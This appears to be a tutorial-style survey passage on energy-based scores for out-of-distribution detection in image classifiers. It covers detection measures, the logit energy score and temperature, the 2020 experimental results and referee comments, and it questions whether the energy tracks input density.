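# Energy scores for out-of-distribution detection, with and without reconstruction error

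## The detection task, its measures and the idea of energy

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained machine-learning model is unlike its training data. A classifier for ten kinds of object assigns one of its ten labels to every image, even an image of something else. A detector runs beside the classifier and flags such images so that a person or a backup system can take over. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a skin-lesion classifier used in a clinic that receives a picture of some other skin condition or of skin with no lesion.

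An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other. Many detectors compute a single score for each input and use only that score to classify it as ID or OOD. "Energy", a term borrowed from statistical physics, refers to several such scores.

### Score, threshold, decision

A detector of this kind consists of a score S(x) for each input x and a threshold λ. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, state the usual rule: accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ, and flag it as OOD otherwise. In their formulation, a share π of the inputs at deployment is OOD, and nobody knows π or what the OOD inputs will look like. The operator therefore sets λ using ID data, commonly at a value that accepts 95% of ID inputs held back from training. This fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%, but the number of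 OOD inputs the detector will miss remains unknown.

Training a detector on both normal and anomalous examples rarely works, because anomalies are scarce, mostly unlabelled, and so varied that no sample represents them all (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*). Detectors instead learn a model of normal data and treat departures from it as suspect. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point where the probability density of normal data is at or below some small threshold. The density itself would therefore serve as the score, but in most applications it is unknown.

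OOD data can resemble the training data closely (near OOD) or hardly at all (far OOD). A common test pairs CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has no label for a house number, so any label it returns is wrong, and the detector should flag the image.

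### Softmax confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one real number per class, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)).

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(y | x) for the correct class y, averaged over the training set. The loss falls as the correct logit rises relative to the others.

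*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the largest of these probabilities, the softmax confidence, as a detection score. The score needs no retraining, and researchers still compare later methods with it. In a test that mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of scenes, a random CIFAR-10 image had higher confidence than a random scene photograph about 95% of the time. But the confidence is misleading if taken at face value, since the paper's classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

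A classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input because its probabilities only compare the known classes with one another. They add up to 100% across those classes, leaving no share for "none of these". Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits of 10, 5 and 5 give the same confidence as logits of 5, 0 and 0, about 98.7%. Cross-entropy training widens the gap between logits on the training images but doesn't directly constrain it on other images. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show an example in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, where a CIFAR-10 image has a confidence of 1.0 and an SVHN house number has 0.99.

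Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input x makes the softmax confidence of a ReLU network tend to 1. A ReLU network, whose units output max(0, t) for an input t, divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. As x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, αx eventually stays within one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others then grows without limit, so the confidence tends to 1. The result requires that no two logits have the same linear part in that region.

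Dividing the logits by a constant does not help, since the gap between them still grows without limit. But the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and αx exceeds it once α is large enough. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the architecture by adding an extra class designed to dominate far from the training data, and proves that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence.

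### Measuring a detector

Most papers report one or more of FPR95, AUROC and AUPR. With ID inputs as the positive class, FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

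Two invented detectors show how the measures work. Each assigns an energy to five ID and five OOD inputs, and a lower energy means a more familiar input.

| | ID energies | OOD energies |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | −12, −11, −10, −9, −4 | −8, −7, −6, −5, −3 |
| Detector B | −12, −11, −10, −9, −8 | −14, −13, −5, −4, −3 |

With only five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all five. Detector A therefore needs a threshold of −4, which also accepts the OOD inputs at −8, −7, −6 and −5, so its FPR95 is 4/5, or 80%. Detector B needs a threshold of only −8, which accepts just the two OOD inputs at −14 and −13, so its FPR95 is 40%.

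AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one ID and one OOD input in which the ID input has the lower energy. There are 25 such pairs here. In detector A, the four lowest ID energies lie below all five OOD energies, which gives 20 correctly ordered pairs, and the remaining ID energy, −4, lies below one OOD energy. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 84%. In detector B, each ID energy lies below three OOD energies, so the AUROC is 15/25, or 60%. Detector A is thus better on AUROC, although B is better on FPR95.

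A formula in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the disagreement. AUROC is one minus the average share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set at each ID input in turn. The shares are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 80% for detector A, and 40% at every threshold for detector B. FPR95 depends on a single threshold, so one stray ID input is enough to raise it sharply.

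The two measures can also disagree on real detectors. Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with an energy computed from the logits and tested both on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC worsened from 91.89% to 90.96%. With CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, FPR95 worsened from 84.59% to 85.82%, while AUROC improved from 71.44% to 73.99%. More often the two measures agree, as *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) found on medical tables, but when a claim of improvement rests on only one of them, it is worth checking the other.

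An AUROC below 50% means that the ranking runs backwards. Flipping the sign of every energy in detector A, for example, changes its AUROC to 4/25, or 16%. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 43% against SVHN for Du and Mordatch's energy-based image generator, which was trained on CIFAR-10. The model ranked SVHN's house numbers as more familiar than images of the training classes more often than not. Reversing the score would raise that AUROC to 57%, but it would lower the same model's AUROC against photographs of celebrities' faces from 69% to 31%.

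AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs accepted. Averaging the precision at each ID input gives detector A an AUPR of 91% and detector B 56%. If OOD inputs count as the positive class instead, the figures are 81% and 79%. AUPR also depends on the mix of the test data, since a random detector's AUPR roughly equals the share of positives. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier against all their OOD sets together. The same scores gave an AUPR of 76% with ID as positive and 98% with OOD as positive, and an AUROC of 91%.

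Hendrycks and Gimpel added AUPR because they considered AUROC less suitable when one class is much more common than the other. McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that AUPR is better under such imbalance. They show that AUPR differs from AUROC in giving extra weight to mistakes among the highest-ranked inputs. Detector B's AUPR is only 56% because its two mistakes are at the very top of the ranking. Whether those mistakes should get more weight depends on what the detector is used for.

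Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers disagree about which class is positive, so two papers can mean different things by FPR95. If OOD is positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the invented scores, that gives 20% for detector A and 100% for detector B, which reverses their earlier ranking.

They also object to choosing a separate threshold for each OOD test set, since a deployed detector has only one. They tested ODIN, a detector that modifies the softmax confidence, with a single threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. At that threshold, ODIN also accepted 4.3% of the OOD images from TinyImageNet, 11.4% from LSUN and 50.9% from SVHN, a set of house numbers, and an average over test sets can hide a failure as large as the one on SVHN.

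### Energy-based models

An energy-based model assigns a single number, the energy, to each configuration of some variables. A configuration can be an image paired with the label "cat", or just the pixels of an image. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) sets out the general framework, in which the energy is low when the parts of a configuration fit together and high when they do not. Detection, which compares an energy with a threshold, is one of the uses it lists.

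The Gibbs distribution converts energies into probabilities. For a model of inputs, Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, write it as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

Z is the partition function, the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. That allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images, and computing Z exactly would require the energy of every one.

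Ranking inputs does not require Z, because Z is the same for every input. For two inputs a and b it cancels:

log p(a) − log p(b) = E(b) − E(a).

If a's energy is 2 lower than b's, its density under the model is e² (about 7.4) times as high, whatever the value of Z. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that adding a constant to all energies leaves the density unchanged, because the change in Z cancels it. A detector needs only the order of the energies and a threshold set from the energies of ID data.

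Training is harder because Z cannot be ignored there. If training only lowered the energy of the training data, the model could lower the energy of every input, and its scores would not distinguish training data from anything else. Song and Kingma show that maximum-likelihood training lowers the energy of training data and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model itself. Drawing those samples usually means starting at some point in the input space and taking many small, noisy steps towards lower energy. This is slow, and stopping early biases the result.

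The ranking also holds only within one model. LeCun and colleagues stress that energies have arbitrary units, so the energies of two separately trained models have no common scale. Adding an energy to a different kind of score raises the same problem. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) rescales an energy and a geometric measure by their mean and standard deviation on ID data before combining them.

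### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder provides a score that needs neither class labels nor a partition function. *NAE, Statistically* (Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that compresses the input x to a latent vector z and a decoder that reconstructs an approximation x′ from z. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error |x − x′|². Because z has fewer dimensions than x, the network cannot simply copy its input and must use regularities in the training data.

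Detection by reconstruction error assumes that an autoencoder trained only on normal data will rebuild new normal inputs as accurately as its training data, and abnormal inputs less accurately, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Either part of this assumption can fail. Salehi and colleagues note that shifting an image by a single pixel can produce a large error even when the autoencoder rebuilds normal images perfectly. Some autoencoders also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well, a failure known as outlier reconstruction.

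Das and colleagues add that the plain reconstruction error has no proper statistical interpretation, because ordinary autoencoder training involves no partition function and so does not tie the error to a probability. Reconstruction and classifier scores were already being compared in 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a detector that assessed how well a network rebuilt its input. It beat softmax confidence on some of their tasks but not all.

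### Three meanings of "energy", and two signs

Papers on OOD detection use the word "energy" for three different things:

- A function of a classifier's logits. Liu and colleagues compute it from an ordinary trained classifier, by summing the exponentials of the logits and taking the negative logarithm.
- A learned function of the input itself, as in the Gibbs distribution above. The image generator in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) is a recent example: one pass through the network yields the energy of an image, without class labels. The energy can also be an autoencoder's reconstruction error, as in the model that Das and colleagues study.
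- A training objective for a latent-variable model, which explains each input through a short vector of hidden variables. Here the energy is a quantity that training reduces, and the detector may use some other score.

A good result for one of these is not evidence for the others, even where the formulas look alike.

The sign of the energy also varies between papers. All energies below follow the convention of LeCun and colleagues, in which lower energy means an input is more like the training data. Liu and colleagues define energy this way but apply the threshold to its negative, so familiar inputs score high. *Catalyst* (2026) calls this negative energy the "energy-based score", and *Energy-Aware NECO* calls it "Energy".

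## Computing an energy score from a classifier's outputs

The energy score that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020 uses only the logits of a trained classifier. It is a post hoc score, so it requires no retraining and does not change the classifier's predicted labels.

### Deriving the score

The derivation begins with an energy for an input and a label together:

E(x, y) = −f_y(x).

A high logit for "cat" thus becomes a low energy for the image paired with the label "cat". For a fixed input, the Gibbs distribution turns these energies into label probabilities:

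p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σᵢ exp(−E(x, i)/T) = exp(f_y(x)/T) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T).

The positive constant T is the temperature. When T = 1, the right-hand side is the ordinary softmax, so the new notation describes the same classifier.

The denominator is a partition function over labels instead of images, and it has only K terms. It also depends on x alone, because the sum runs over every label. Setting exp(−E(x)/T) equal to this sum and solving for E(x) gives the energy score:

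E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T).

Physicists call a quantity of this form the Helmholtz free energy. A single large logit is enough to make it low.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) had already given the same formula with T = 1 in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They treated exp(f_y(x)) as an unnormalised joint density of inputs and labels, then summed over the labels to get an unnormalised density of inputs. They also noted that adding a constant to all the logits of one input shifts its energy without changing the softmax. They used this spare degree of freedom to train a classifier that also generates images. Liu and colleagues instead computed the energy from classifiers trained in the ordinary way. They argue that it follows the probability density of the inputs, but one can compute and test the score without accepting that argument.

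### Using it as a detector

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the input through the classifier once and keep the logits.
2. Compute E(x), normally with T = 1.
3. Accept the input as ID if E(x) is at or below a threshold, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

The threshold comes from held-back ID inputs, as usual. The classifier has to produce the logits anyway, so the detector adds very little computation.

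Exponentials of large logits can exceed the largest number a computer can store. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic this happens once a logit passes about 88. The remedy is to subtract the largest logit, m, before taking exponentials and to put it back afterwards:

E(x) = −m − T log Σᵢ exp((fᵢ(x) − m)/T).

This shift makes the largest exponent zero and doesn't change the result. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recommends it for a closely related function.

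If a three-class classifier gives one input the logits (10, 2, 1), that input's energy at T = 1 is −10 − log(1 + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹), or about −10.0005. A second input with logits (5, −3, −4) has an energy of about −5.0005. The second set of logits is the first with 5 subtracted from each, so both inputs have the same softmax confidence, 0.9995, but the first has a lower energy and so scores as clearly more familiar.

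### Softmax confidence and the largest logit

At T = 1 the two scores differ by exactly one term. With f_max(x) for the largest logit, taking the logarithm of softmax confidence gives

log max_y p(y | x) = f_max(x) − log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) = E(x) + f_max(x).

According to Liu and colleagues, ID inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit than OOD inputs. The log of softmax confidence is the sum of these two terms, so the differences partly cancel and the two kinds of input become harder to tell apart. Liu and colleagues call softmax confidence a biased score for this reason.

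The CIFAR-10 image and SVHN house number mentioned earlier, with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, have energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The identity implies that their largest logits are about 11.2 and 7.1. Nearly all the difference in energy therefore comes from the size of the largest logit, which the softmax removes. This single pair, chosen for illustration, shows the mechanism but not how often it matters.

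Rearranging the identity gives −E(x) = f_max(x) − log max_y p(y | x). The confidence lies between 1/K and 1, so the negative energy exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. When the classifier is confident, the energy is nearly equal to −f_max(x). *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also splits the negative energy into the largest logit and a non-negative remainder. It proves that scaling up the features that enter the last layer raises the largest logit's share of the negative energy towards 100%, provided that this logit is positive and the layer has no bias term.

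One could therefore use the largest logit alone. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed this score, called MaxLogit, in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. They reasoned that a classifier with hundreds of similar classes often divides its probability among several of them, so a familiar image can have low confidence just because its exact class is hard to determine. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, MaxLogit raised the average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. The 2020 comparisons by Liu and colleagues do not include MaxLogit, so they don't show how much of the energy score's advantage comes from the largest logit alone.

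What separates the three scores is their treatment of the other logits, as Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, explain. When the largest logit stays fixed and another rises, the energy score makes the input look more familiar, softmax confidence makes it look less familiar, and MaxLogit does not change. Two invented inputs illustrate this:

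| Logits | Largest logit | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 10 | 0.9995 | −10.0005 |
| 10, 9.9, 1 | 10 | 0.525 | −10.64 |

If the second input is a photograph of a dog that looks like a cat, the energy score correctly marks it as familiar, and softmax confidence is too low. But an unfamiliar object might also raise several logits at once. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The largest logit was lower for OOD images than for ID images, but the logits for the remaining classes were higher. Those higher logits make an image look more familiar under the energy score, when they should count as evidence that it is OOD.

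### Temperature

Temperature controls how much the other logits contribute. Its effect is easiest to see after splitting the negative energy into two parts:

−E(x) = T log K + T log[(1/K) Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)].

The first term is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. The second is mellowmax. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* proves that mellowmax approaches the maximum of its arguments as its parameter ω goes to infinity, and their mean as ω goes to zero.

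As T approaches 0, the energy tends to −m, where m is the largest logit, so the ranking follows the largest logit. Factoring exp(m/T) out of the sum leaves a term exp((fᵢ − m)/T) for each logit. This term shrinks to zero for every logit smaller than m and equals 1 for every logit equal to m, so the remaining sum approaches the number of logits tied for the maximum. The logarithm of that number is constant, so its product with T goes to zero.

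As T grows, every exponent fᵢ/T approaches zero. For small u, exp(u) is close to 1 + u, so the average of the exponentials is close to 1 plus the mean logit divided by T. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by T leaves the mean logit. The ranking therefore follows the mean logit, and the largest logit affects it only by contributing to that mean.

The two limits can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. If input A has logits (10, 2, 0) and input B has logits (7, 6, 5), A has the larger maximum, but B has the larger mean, 6 against 4.

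| Temperature | Energy of A | Energy of B | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | −10 | −7 | A |
| 1 | −10.00 | −7.41 | A |
| 5 | −11.45 | −11.56 | B |
| 1,000 | −1,102.62 | −1,104.61 | B |

Liu and colleagues varied T from 1 to 1,000 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and found that FPR95 rose with T. They attribute this to a larger T making the predictions more uniform and the energies harder to tell apart. As T grows, the energy's ranking of inputs also approaches a ranking by mean logit, which suggests a more specific reason, that the mean logit contains little information about whether an input is familiar.

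For a single training example, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is p(i | x) − 1 for the correct class and p(i | x) for every other class. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021) point out in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching* that these derivatives add up to zero, so training pushes the correct logit up by as much as it pushes the others down in total. They infer that the mean logit keeps its initial value. In four ResNet image classifiers, that value averaged between −0.0002 and 0.025 over 6,000 runs with different random seeds.

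The inference is slightly too strong because the logits share most of the network's weights, and a change to those weights can move the mean indirectly. *Grokking or Glitching* (2026) gives a more exact result for the last layer, which has one weight vector per class. In exact arithmetic, the average of these vectors receives zero gradient from the cross-entropy loss. If the last layer has no bias term, the mean logit is the product of this average vector and the input's features, so the loss can change the mean only by changing the features.

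Measurements also suggest that the average logit is a poor detection score. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it and obtained an AUROC of 47.9% on the PASCAL VOC photographs and 55.5% on the COCO photographs, close to guessing. The largest logit achieved 90.9% and 90.3%. Their classifiers could assign several labels to one image and used a separate probability for each label, so the argument about cross-entropy gradients does not apply to them directly. Liang, Hou and colleagues also found that the mean logits of ID and OOD images were often similar in CLIP.

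Large temperatures had the opposite effect on softmax confidence. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a temperature as high as 1,000 before applying the softmax. Detection improved as T rose, with little further gain above about 100. For large T, the softmax confidence is approximately

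(1/K) · [1 + (f_max(x) − mean logit)/T].

At a high temperature, softmax confidence ranks inputs by the gap between their largest logit and their mean logit. If the mean hardly varies between inputs, it ranks them by their largest logit, as the energy score does at a low temperature.

Liu and colleagues recommend T = 1 and describe the energy score as parameter-free. They tested only temperatures of 1 and above, so their results do not cover lower temperatures, where the score approaches MaxLogit. Doubling every logit has the same effect on the ranking as halving T, so T = 1 can have a different effect on two classifiers whose logits differ in scale.

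### The 2020 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the score on WideResNet, a convolutional image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. For the two CIFAR classifiers, they used six OOD datasets: Textures (images of surface patterns), SVHN, and four sets of scene photographs (Places365, LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN). Both LSUN sets come from the same collection, but LSUN-Crop contains small patches cut from the pictures and LSUN-Resize contains whole pictures shrunk down.

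Liu and colleagues compared energy with softmax confidence and two other post hoc detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN also uses softmax confidence, but first nudges each pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. Liang, Li and Srikant found that this usually raises the confidence of ID images more than that of OOD images. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the network's features for each class and measures how far a new input's features lie from these distributions. Liu and colleagues used features from the second-to-last layer.

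These are the FPR95 values, in per cent, for the classifier trained on CIFAR-10:

| OOD test set | Softmax | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 49.12 | 15.00 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 33.55 | 12.89 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 57.40 | 68.57 |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80 | 8.26 | 15.52 | 39.22 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15 | 27.58 | 26.62 | 42.62 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 32.05 | 44.18 |
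| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 35.71 | 37.08 |

The energy score had a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence on every set, averaging 18 percentage points lower. The other measures changed much less. Average AUROC rose from 90.90% to 91.88%, and average AUPR fell from 97.92% to 97.83%.

AUROC fell on two sets, slightly on SVHN and from 88.50% to 85.22% on Textures, although FPR95 improved on Textures. With energy, the detector accepted fewer textures than with softmax confidence at the threshold that admits 95% of ID images, so it must have accepted more at some stricter thresholds. Some textures evidently had energies as low as those of very typical CIFAR-10 images. An operator who chooses a stricter threshold because they can tolerate more false alarms might do better with softmax confidence on such data.

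With CIFAR-100 the task was harder for every score:

| OOD test set | Softmax | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 83.29 | 79.41 | 79.27 | 39.39 |
| SVHN | 84.59 | 85.82 | 84.66 | 57.52 |
| Places365 | 82.84 | 80.56 | 87.88 | 88.83 |
| LSUN-Crop | 66.54 | 35.32 | 55.55 | 91.18 |
| LSUN-Resize | 82.42 | 79.47 | 71.96 | 21.23 |
| iSUN | 82.80 | 81.04 | 68.51 | 26.10 |
| Average | 80.41 | 73.60 | 74.64 | 54.04 |

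About three quarters of the energy score's improvement in FPR95 over softmax confidence comes from LSUN-Crop alone. Without that set, the average FPR95 falls only from 83.2% to 81.3%, so the detector still misses about four in five OOD images. AUROC improves more evenly, rising on all six sets, and its average goes from 75.53% to 79.56%.

Energy's small lead over ODIN also depends on two test sets, Places365 and LSUN-Crop. ODIN had the lower FPR95 on Textures, SVHN, LSUN-Resize and iSUN with both classifiers. But ODIN requires choosing a temperature and a perturbation size, while energy can be used at T = 1 with no such choice. In their experiments, Liang, Li and Srikant chose both ODIN settings using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD test set. An operator who does not know what the OOD inputs will look like cannot do this.

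The Mahalanobis detector was much better than energy on some sets and much worse on others. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, it accepted 15% of textures where energy accepted 53%, but 39% of LSUN-Crop images where energy accepted 8%. Its average AUROC of 93.27% was higher than energy's, but its average FPR95 was worse. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, it had the best average on both measures, although it accepted 91% of LSUN-Crop images. On LSUN-Resize and iSUN, the better detector depended on the classifier, as energy was better for CIFAR-10 and Mahalanobis was far better for CIFAR-100.

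The most consistent result came from the classifier trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 replacing SVHN among the OOD sets. Average FPR95 fell from 22.52% with softmax confidence to 13.83% with energy. Energy was better on all six sets, with improvements ranging from 5.6 points on LSUN-Crop to 11.5 points on LSUN-Resize. Average AUROC rose from 96.33% to 97.18%. The paper gives no ODIN or Mahalanobis results for this classifier.

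### The referees' questions

In one of the four reviews NeurIPS published, a referee called the novelty of Liu and colleagues' method questionable because Grathwohl and colleagues had already used an energy from the logits for detection. The referee was also puzzled that the earlier results were much worse, since the two energies have the same formula and the partition function only adds a constant to the log-density. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, Grathwohl and colleagues reported an AUROC of 67%, compared with 91% for Liu and colleagues' score. Grathwohl and colleagues had trained their classifier differently, to model the images as well as the labels. But the referee credited Liu and colleagues with choosing no parameters on the OOD test data.

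A referee also objected to the raw logits and suggested normalising them first, by replacing each logit with the logarithm of its class probability, so that scores from different networks would be comparable. This cannot work for the energy score, because normalisation discards the size of the logits, which the score uses. The exponentials of the log-probabilities are the probabilities themselves, which add up to 1, so every input would have an energy of log 1 = 0.

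Two referees pointed out that all the ID data in the submitted version came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The SVHN experiment in the published paper partly addresses this, though SVHN also consists of small images in ten classes. One referee asked why the results had no standard deviations. In the published appendix, Liu and colleagues state that each result is an average over ten random batches of samples, but they still give no measure of spread. This omission matters little for the 18-point improvement on CIFAR-10, but more for the comparison with ODIN on CIFAR-100, where the averages differ by about one point.

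All four reviewers supported accepting the paper by Liu and colleagues. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, judged its method easier to use than the Mahalanobis detector or Grathwohl and colleagues' model, but encouraged tests on more architectures and on non-image data.

Later results show that the architecture matters a great deal. Shijo and colleagues compared the three logit scores on networks trained to recognise the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs. ResNet-50d and MobileNetV3 are convolutional networks, and Swin is a transformer. The FPR95 values, in per cent, were:

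| Score | ResNet-50d | MobileNetV3 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 77.82 | 74.95 | 54.19 |
| MaxLogit | 80.26 | 66.39 | 47.94 |
| Energy | 86.06 | 64.33 | 48.67 |

Energy was the best of the three on MobileNetV3 and the worst on ResNet-50d, although the two networks have similar ImageNet accuracy (77.9% and 77.2%). Shijo and colleagues trace the difference to the logits below the maximum. They sorted each input's logits by size and found that the logit at a given rank could be higher for ID images in one network and higher for OOD images in another. A higher logit always shifts the energy score toward ID, which suited MobileNetV3 but not ResNet-50d.

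## Whether the energy score tracks how likely an input is

Liu and colleagues explain the energy score's results with a theoretical argument that the score follows the probability density of the inputs, so that inputs with low energy are common in the training distribution. If this were true, thresholding the energy would amount to thresholding the density, and would not require training a generative model.

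### The density argument

The argument begins by applying the Gibbs distribution to inputs. With T = 1,

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, so log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z.

The normalizing constant Z is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking, and a lower energy means a higher p(x). Softmax confidence does not track p(x) in this way because it includes an extra term for the largest logit.

The algebra is correct, but p(x) is only the density that the classifier's energy defines. Any energy function with a finite Z defines such a density, even one that gives its lowest energies to images of house numbers. The ranking helps a detector only if the classifier's density resembles the distribution the training data came from.

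The energy score tracks how likely an input is only if training makes it do so. Burapacheep and Li (2024) give the usual reasoning for a score of the same form in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*. Cross-entropy training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. The correct class's term dominates the sum of exponentials, so the energy of a training input should fall overall.

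Later papers repeated the density claim. For example, *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) justifies using the energy score by describing it as "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

### Shifting the logits

Adding the same number c(x) to all the logits of an input x changes its energy from E(x) to E(x) − c(x), where c can be any function of the input. The softmax doesn't change, so the cross-entropy loss stays the same.

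The loss therefore does not determine the energy. Choosing c(x) = 2E(x) negates every energy and reverses the ranking of inputs. For the CIFAR-10 classifier tested against SVHN, this would change the AUROC from 91% to 9% without changing the loss, the accuracy or any softmax confidence.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an example in which the true density is known. Each class i follows a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μᵢ, and all classes are equally common and share one covariance matrix Σ. The correct class probabilities then come from the logits

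fᵢ(x) = −½ (x − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μᵢ),

and the energy computed from these logits equals −log p(x) plus a constant. Expanding the square produces the term −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the same for every class. Dropping it leaves the class probabilities unchanged and makes the logits linear in x, but the energy no longer follows the density.

With two classes on a line, means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1, the values are:

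| x | True density | Energy, quadratic logits | Energy, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 8.00 | −10.00 |

The point x = 6 is about 3,000 times less likely than the class centre at x = 2. The quadratic logits give it a much higher energy than the centre, as they should, but the linear logits give it a much lower one. With linear logits, the energy keeps falling as x moves outwards, so Z is infinite and the energy does not define a density. The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes logits that are linear in its features.

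None of this makes the energy of a real classifier arbitrary. Training starts from particular weights and follows a particular algorithm, which together select one of the many energies that fit the same probabilities. The mean logit offers a clue to which one. Averaging the identity log p(i | x) = fᵢ(x) + E(x) over the K classes gives

E(x) = (1/K) Σᵢ log p(i | x) − mean logit.

As explained earlier, cross-entropy training has little direct effect on the mean logit. If the mean logit were the same for all inputs, the energy would rank them by their average log-probability across the classes. An input would then have low energy when the classifier gives the wrong labels very low probabilities. The energy could separate inputs whose softmax confidences are all close to 1, but it would not measure how common those inputs are.

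*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives another interpretation that doesn't require a density, treating the negative energy as a smooth approximation of the largest logit.

### What a training step does to the energy

The claim that training lowers the energy of training inputs is easiest to check by treating the logits of one input as free numbers that gradient descent can change directly. Write pᵢ for the probability of class i and y for the correct class. A step of size s raises the correct logit by s(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by s·pᵢ. The derivative of the energy with respect to logit i is −pᵢ, so for a small step the energy changes by

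s (Σᵢ pᵢ² − p_y).

The sum Σᵢ pᵢ² is an average of the probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The step therefore never raises the energy if the classifier already ranks the correct class first, but it can if another class ranks first.

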